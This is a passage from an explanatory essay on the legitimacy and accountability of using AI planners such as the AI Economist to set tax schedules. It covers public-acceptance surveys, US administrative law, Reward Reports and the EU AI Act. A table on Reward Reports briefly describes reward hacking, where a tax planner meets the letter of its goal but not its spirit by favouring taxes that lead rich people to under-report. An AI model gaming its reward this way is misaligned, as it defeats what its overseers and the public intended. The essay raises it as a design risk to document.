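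| Case | When people settled the objective | Who could see it | Who could stop the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek border testing | Around the launch, in regular meetings between designers and officials | Officials at the time, and the public later through papers and code | Officials, who also made every decision about the grey list |
| US audits of credit claimants | When the IRS designed the programme | The public in outline, the IRS in detail | A taxpayer can appeal against the result of her own audit |
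| Boston start times | Before the program computed the schedule | Officials and modellers, while parents didn't know all the factors | The city, which withdrew the whole schedule before it took effect |

In each case, officials and experts chose the objective before most of the people affected saw any results. That mattered least in Greece, where nearly everyone wanted to catch infected travellers and a mistaken choice meant a day or two of isolation for a traveller.

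Boston published the full list of new school times months before they were due to take effect, so thousands of parents discovered on the same day that they had the same complaint. IRS audits, by contrast, reach people one at a time, and the agency keeps the details of selection secret to stop people from gaming the system. A Black taxpayer who received an audit letter had no way of knowing that it was part of a pattern. Researchers needed access to nearly all the country's tax returns to establish the pattern.

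A table of tax rates that a legislature debates before passing would be like the Boston schedule in this respect. A planner that adjusted different people's taxes as it learned would be more like the audits, and the people it harmed might not find each other for years.

### Do people accept public decisions made by AI?

Survey experiments can separate some of the reasons people object. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Each description showed, at random, either officials doing the work or AI doing it with clear benefits. Some of the AI versions added a drawback: people couldn't properly contest its decisions, the state could no longer manage without it, or nobody could see how it worked.

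Hearing about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When people also read that decisions were hard to contest, their sense of losing control reached 5.36, and the other two drawbacks had almost the same effect. All three drawbacks also lowered trust below its level for human officials.

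People therefore seem to mind being unable to contest a decision much more than they mind AI's involvement in it. The experiment can't quite establish this, because no participants read about human officials whose decisions were equally hard to contest. They might have disliked those decisions just as much.

Public acceptance also depends on how much control humans keep. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich. Participants considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers.

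Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about how sites for wind farms are chosen. Half read that an AI system proposed the sites, using data that included local opinion, and half read that a citizens' council proposed them. Officials made the final decision in both versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the AI version 0.23 points lower for how much say citizens had. There was no significant difference in how fair they thought the process was or how well they liked the decision.

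That difference is small, given that one group read about citizens meeting to discuss the sites and the other about a computer analysing citizens' opinions. Lünich and colleagues note that the gap may reflect the council more than the AI, and might shrink in a comparison with ordinary planning by officials. The wind farms were also imaginary, and Boston's parents might likewise have given an AI-assisted timetable a moderate score before they saw their own school's start time.

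In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) studied how people respond to decisions they disagree with. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed these experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display led them to see the decisions as more legitimate and to understand other people's views better.

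Something similar might have helped in Boston, where parents knew exactly what they would lose but had heard much less about the teenagers who would sleep longer. After the withdrawal, the *Boston Globe* published a simulation that let readers change the priorities and see the effects, and Ito thinks it would have been extremely useful from the start. But such a display could reconcile people to their losses under a bad schedule just as well as under a good one. It would be safer if people who were still unhappy after using it could get the schedule changed.

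## Who can challenge a rule that was made by maximising a reward?

Boston parents got the school timetable withdrawn because the city had published it months ahead and everyone knew which committee had approved it. Ordinary rule-making is designed to provide both advance notice and a known decision-maker. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and explain its reasons when it issues the final version, which a named official signs. People who object can ask a court to strike the rule down, and the agency or Congress can repeal it later.

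These duties respond to what Caputo (2026) calls the "capability-accountability trap" in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Governments need experts to regulate complicated things, but expertise makes an agency's decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Records and stated reasons help, but Caputo adds that such requirements have piled up until they make government less effective and harder to understand.

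Legislatures set most taxes themselves, and Congress doesn't have to give reasons for a tax rate. US courts will usually uphold a tax law if they can think of any rational basis for it. People affected by a general tax also have no right to a hearing. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) cites two Supreme Court cases on when taxpayers have that right. In 1908 the Court gave Denver landowners a right to be heard about a special tax, because the city had based it on facts about each owner's situation. In 1915 it refused a hearing to people challenging an across-the-board tax. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to many people, they are protected by their power over those who make it.

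Voters keep that power if a legislature debates and passes a learned schedule, but they have much less of it if a ministry adopts the trained policy instead. If the planner also set different rates according to facts about individuals, the 1908 case suggests that each of those individuals should get a hearing.

### Which procedures matter in themselves?

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, looks for the values that legal procedures serve, and lists five:

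- authorship: people know the rules in advance and have a chance to influence them
- transparency: they can find out how the rules are working and who applies them
- consistency: officials apply the rules in the same way to everyone
- accountability: officials answer for misconduct
- resistibility: people can refuse to go along when other checks fail

Lazar thinks limits on rulers lead to better decisions, and are also valuable in themselves because they make rulers and ruled more equal. Imagining a planner that never makes mistakes helps separate the two reasons. Public comments would have no errors to catch, so much of the case for consultation would disappear. People would still want notice of next year's rates so they could plan. But a taxpayer would have no say in what she owed other people, and nobody would have to answer her. So stated reasons, a responsible official and the power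 of repeal would keep more of their value under a perfect planner than a hearing about the facts would. Real planners make mistakes, so both reasons apply to them.

Lazar also points out that law has some "accidental virtues". A law has to be public to work, because people can't obey a rule they don't know about, and people can still disobey it. Automatic enforcement can remove both the publicity and the ability to disobey. In 1990 millions of people in Britain didn't pay a new flat-rate local tax, and the government replaced it three years later. If the tax had come straight out of their bank accounts, they would have lost that form of protest, and the government could have changed the rate without telling anyone.

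Resistibility is an awkward value to defend in taxation, because the people best at resisting taxes are often rich and have good accountants. But they mostly resist quietly, whereas Lazar is concerned with open refusal that other people can see and join.

### One objector and five choices

Suppose a country adopts a tax schedule like the one the AI Economist learned for four citizens, with its highest rates on middle incomes. An electrician who earns $100,000 pays 60 per cent on her last dollar, while a lawyer who earns $180,000 pays 20 per cent. The electrician could object to five choices the designers made.

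The government could publish the weights in its reward formula, the alternatives it rejected and the tax schedule each alternative would have produced. It could defend the formula with ordinary political reasons, such as a belief that equality matters as much as total income. A taxpayer could reply that the formula ignores how many hours people work. A legislature could change the formula and order the system to be retrained. A court probably couldn't, unless the formula broke a statute or the constitution, because judges generally leave the choice between lawful goals to politicians.

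The government could list the taxes and exemptions that the planner may change, and explain that a short list is easier to control. An electrician might suspect that the planner taxed her heavily because it could not tax land or inheritances. She could ask the government to add those taxes to the list, train the planner again and see whether her rate fell. A legislature could add or remove items, and a court could forbid an unlawful one, such as a separate tax rate for each religion.

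**The simulated population.** The government could publish the simulated citizens' utility function and the data behind it, and defend them with evidence about how real people respond to taxes. The electrician might show that real electricians cut their hours far more than the simulated ones. A legislature could demand a better model, and a court could send the rule back if an agency had ignored strong evidence. However, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) note in *Regulating by Robot* that US agencies may be able to withhold the part of a model that simulates whether people comply with a rule, because disclosing it could help people break the law. In a tax simulator, that part would be the model of tax evasion.

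The government could release the code, the settings and every discarded training run. Its reasons would be technical, for example that it stopped training when the score levelled off. If ten runs had nearly identical scores but set the electrician's rate anywhere between 45 and 65 per cent, she could fairly say that only chance had put it at 60. A legislature could then choose the run with the lowest rate for her while barely lowering the score, and a court could ask why the agency hadn't considered it.

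The government could publish every rate in the schedule, but the only reason it could give for them is that together they scored highest. A legislature could still cut the electrician's rate by hand, but it would have to rerun the simulator to estimate the effects, because her rate also affects other people's incomes. A court could annul the schedule, but it would have no principle for deciding what the rate should have been.

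### Why "it scored highest" is a limited reason

The electrician could challenge her tax rate more easily if the government had used Saez's formula. With the values from earlier (G = 0.4 and α = 2), an elasticity of 0.2 gives a rate of 60 per cent. If she could show that people with incomes like hers have an elasticity of 0.4, the rate would be 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 2 × 0.4), or about 43 per cent. The government would then have to dispute her evidence or explain why it was keeping the higher rate. A learned schedule has no such number for her to correct, because its rates are scored together as a whole table.

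Officials could partly make up for this by changing only her rate in the simulation and letting the simulated citizens adapt. Suppose cutting it from 60 to 40 per cent lowers the score from 46.0 to 45.8. She could then argue that it is worth losing 0.4 per cent of the score to avoid taxing electricians more heavily than lawyers. Such figures would give her a real argument about her own bracket, and a legislature should ask for them before it votes. They still wouldn't give her a principle for checking whether the state treats other people the same way.

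A high score also justifies a rule only to people who accept the formula. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) explains what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistaken belief that superior knowledge automatically brings authority. A doctor may know which diet is best for a patient but has no right to impose it. Similarly, a planner may be good at raising the score, but that doesn't show that anyone has a right to make the electrician live by the result.

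Existing tax rates often have weak reasons behind them too. The top rate of US federal income tax is 37 per cent, a number nobody could derive from a principle. But politicians negotiated it, and voters can press them or their successors to change it.

### Could US law accommodate a planner?

Three years before the AI Economist, Coglianese and Lehr imagined something close to its planner. A workplace-safety agency would simulate employers that learn to respond to possible rules, and a simulated regulator would pick the rule with the best results. People would write the possible rules and the goal. Coglianese and Lehr also gave a small existing example, the traffic lights in Los Angeles. A machine-learning system controls them, and no official can really explain why a particular light is red at a particular moment.

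Coglianese and Lehr argue that US law can accommodate rule-making by algorithm. Congress may give an agency power to make rules only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest", so a precise formula should pass easily. Courts have objected when Congress handed rule-making power to private companies, but an algorithm has no business interests. Coglianese and Lehr compare it to a thermometer, which an agency can use to find the best temperature for storing fish without delegating its power to the instrument.

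The comparison works for a program that predicts how much revenue a tax will raise, but less well for a planner, because the best tax rate depends on what the planner's designers value, whereas the temperature of a fish doesn't. The precise formula may also come from the wrong people. If Congress asks for taxes that are "fair and efficient" and an analyst decides how much weight equality gets, the analyst's formula adds nothing to the guidance Congress gave. Coglianese and Lehr warn that junior analysts could make far-reaching choices without realising it, and that senior officials might not understand the details.

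The Supreme Court also requires an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Coglianese and Lehr think an agency could do this by disclosing the goal, the method of optimisation and the input variables. It might be able to keep a contractor's techniques secret, in which case the public would know why the agency chose a rule but not fully how. Judges usually defer to agencies on complicated models. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The electrician could therefore lose even after finding real faults in the simulator.

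*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), by the same two researchers, adds that an agency can be transparent by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. That may satisfy a court, but the electrician wouldn't learn from it why she pays more than the lawyer.

Their defence supports a fixed table of tax rates much better than a trained policy that changes the rates every year. They say that if new data led an algorithm to choose a different rule, the agency would have to repeat the rule-making process unless it qualified for an exemption. A rule that merely left future choices to an algorithm might not provide enough reasons or transparency. They also expect people to keep making the most important decisions, because value judgements are hard to put into a formula. Setting a national income tax would surely be one of those decisions.

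They relied partly on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, but in 2025 it kept the lenient test for an intelligible principle. An agency would now find it harder to read an old statute as permission to use a planner, but Congress could probably still give that permission explicitly.

Citron is much more worried about automation. She argues that older systems for handling welfare benefits and other public programmes make rules and decide individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards that normally apply to either. Programmers change the rules when they translate them into code, and the public can't see or debate the new versions.

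Officials who run hearings tend to assume that the computer is right, so hearings don't solve the problem. An expert could show otherwise, but courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing its cost against its benefits. Suppose finding an error costs $50,000 and the error costs one taxpayer $2,000. She won't get an expert, even if the same error affects 10,000 people and costs them $20 million in total. Citron therefore proposes "technological due process", which includes official checks on the system itself, so that less depends on individuals challenging their own results. The audit that found the tariff error in RICE-N is a good model for such checks.

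In the systems Citron studied, an investigator could compare the code with a written rule. A learned tax schedule has no earlier written version, so the investigator would have to compare the reward with what the legislature asked for. A legislature that asked for a utilitarian tax, for example, might not notice that the AI Economist's "utilitarian" reward gives extra weight to the poor.

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) argued that responsible use of machine learning might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice. In *The Automated Administrative State*, however, Calo and Citron (2021) described a "crisis of legitimacy", because people accept agencies' power on the understanding that the agencies are experts. Each argument could be right about a different kind of system. Staff exercise expertise when they use a simulator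 to test their own proposals, but they lose some of their claim to it if they can't explain the schedule they are defending.

### What goes into a Reward Report

Gilbert and colleagues want their Reward Reports to document four design choices, each linked to a risk:

| Design choice | Risk | How it could affect a tax planner |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Information flows where it shouldn't | A planner with a 20-year horizon could benefit from school and health records, because they help predict earnings |
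| What counts as reward | Reward hacking, where the system meets the letter of the goal but not its spirit | A planner rewarded for equal reported incomes could favour taxes that lead rich people to report less |
| What information to leave out | Regulatory capture, where public bodies reshape an area of life to suit the system | Officials could start to define hardship by annual income because the planner measures nothing else |
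| How several learning agents interact | Goodhart's law | Taxpayers could learn the planner's habits and time their income to suit them |

A report has six parts. The example below is for a finance ministry that wants to use a tax schedule from the ten-citizen AI Economist. Its technical details come from the experiments, and the ministry's plans are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The tax policy unit will propose one schedule for the next budget. The system won't change any rates after that. |
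| Optimisation intent | Maximise equality × total income. We rejected utility weighted by inverse income. We will also monitor the lowest incomes. Known failure: high earners move income between years. |
| Institutional interface | The legislature can amend or reject the schedule. Taxpayers have 90 days to comment. We can't give an intuitive explanation of individual rates. |
| Implementation | Seven rates, in steps of 5 percentage points. The richest citizen's income has zero weight. Simulated citizens can't emigrate, hide income or vote. |
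| Evaluation | Scored over 8.6 per cent more than Saez's formula in the simulator used for training. We haven't tested the schedule in any other simulator. |
| System maintenance | Review every year, or sooner if revenue falls 3 per cent below the forecast. Record each change and the reason for it. |

Even this short version would let the electrician ask why the richest person's income has zero weight, or why nobody tested the schedule in a second simulator. A legislator might object to the schedule just from learning that the simulated country had ten citizens.

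Gilbert and colleagues want designers to keep updating the report after it is first written. In its last part, designers would log each change, commit to regular reviews of the report, and list in advance the events that would trigger an earlier review. If revenue fell short, for instance, the ministry would have to record whether it had changed the reward, the simulated citizens or nothing. A later reader could then see whether the system had drifted from what the legislature approved.

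The reports could also help people who sue over harm from an automated system, because they often struggle to prove that its designers should have foreseen the harm. If a report lists people moving their income between years as a known failure, the ministry can't easily claim that it was unforeseeable.

A follow-up paper by members of the same team, first released in 2022, included sample reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control system. The researchers wrote these as illustrations, so they don't show whether a government department would be as frank about its own system.

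### Does the EU AI Act reach general rules?

One duty in the European Union's AI Act resembles part of a Reward Report. The makers of high-risk systems must document their main design choices, including what the system is "designed to optimise for". The document is for regulators, who don't have to publish it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

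The list of sensitive uses covers systems that decide who gets public benefits, rate people's credit, sort job applicants or help judges apply the law to a particular case. It doesn't mention setting a general rule such as a tax schedule, a tariff or an interest rate. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but only decisions about them individually. The electrician would therefore probably have no claim under the Act, even though the schedule affects every taxpayer. The Act would probably cover a system that set each person's benefits.

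This gap is understandable because the Act is mainly about protecting individuals and keeping products safe, and legislatures already have their own procedures for making general rules. But those procedures work best when someone can say what each part of a bill is for.

### Can people change what they can see?

One objection to Reward Reports is that they make a reward visible without making it open to change. Rost describes how the political scientist Mark Bovens divides accountability into transparency, having to justify decisions to an appropriate body, and facing consequences if the justifications are inadequate. A Reward Report provides transparency and gives a court or committee material for questions, but it doesn't create any consequences. A ministry could truthfully write "none" under the report's heading for recourse.

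The designers also write the report, so they decide which rejected alternatives to mention. Someone who objects to the rule may never learn that nobody considered the option she preferred.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that the reports should feed into existing law, so that courts and regulators impose the consequences. This is reasonable for a company that runs self-driving cars, because injured people can sue it. It is weaker for taxes, because courts rarely overturn them and nobody can sue a legislature for choosing the wrong exponent. In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (2022), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq make the related argument that the costs and benefits of AI in regulation depend largely on the legal framework around it.

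A state could build such a framework by requiring a minister to sign the reward function and defend it in person. Dai gives a reason to require a human. An agent is morally responsible only if it faces a moral choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes, and Dai argues that AI systems don't meet this standard. Although the electrician can't hold a planner responsible for her tax rate, she can hold the minister responsible for using the planner to set it.

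The state could also let a set number of taxpayers demand a new training run with a different weight or a different simulated population, and require a written answer to the results. Otherwise only people who can afford the computing time and expertise could test the government's choices.

Finally, the schedule could expire unless the legislature renews it. Income tax in the United Kingdom already works this way. It is legally temporary, and Parliament has to impose it again every year.
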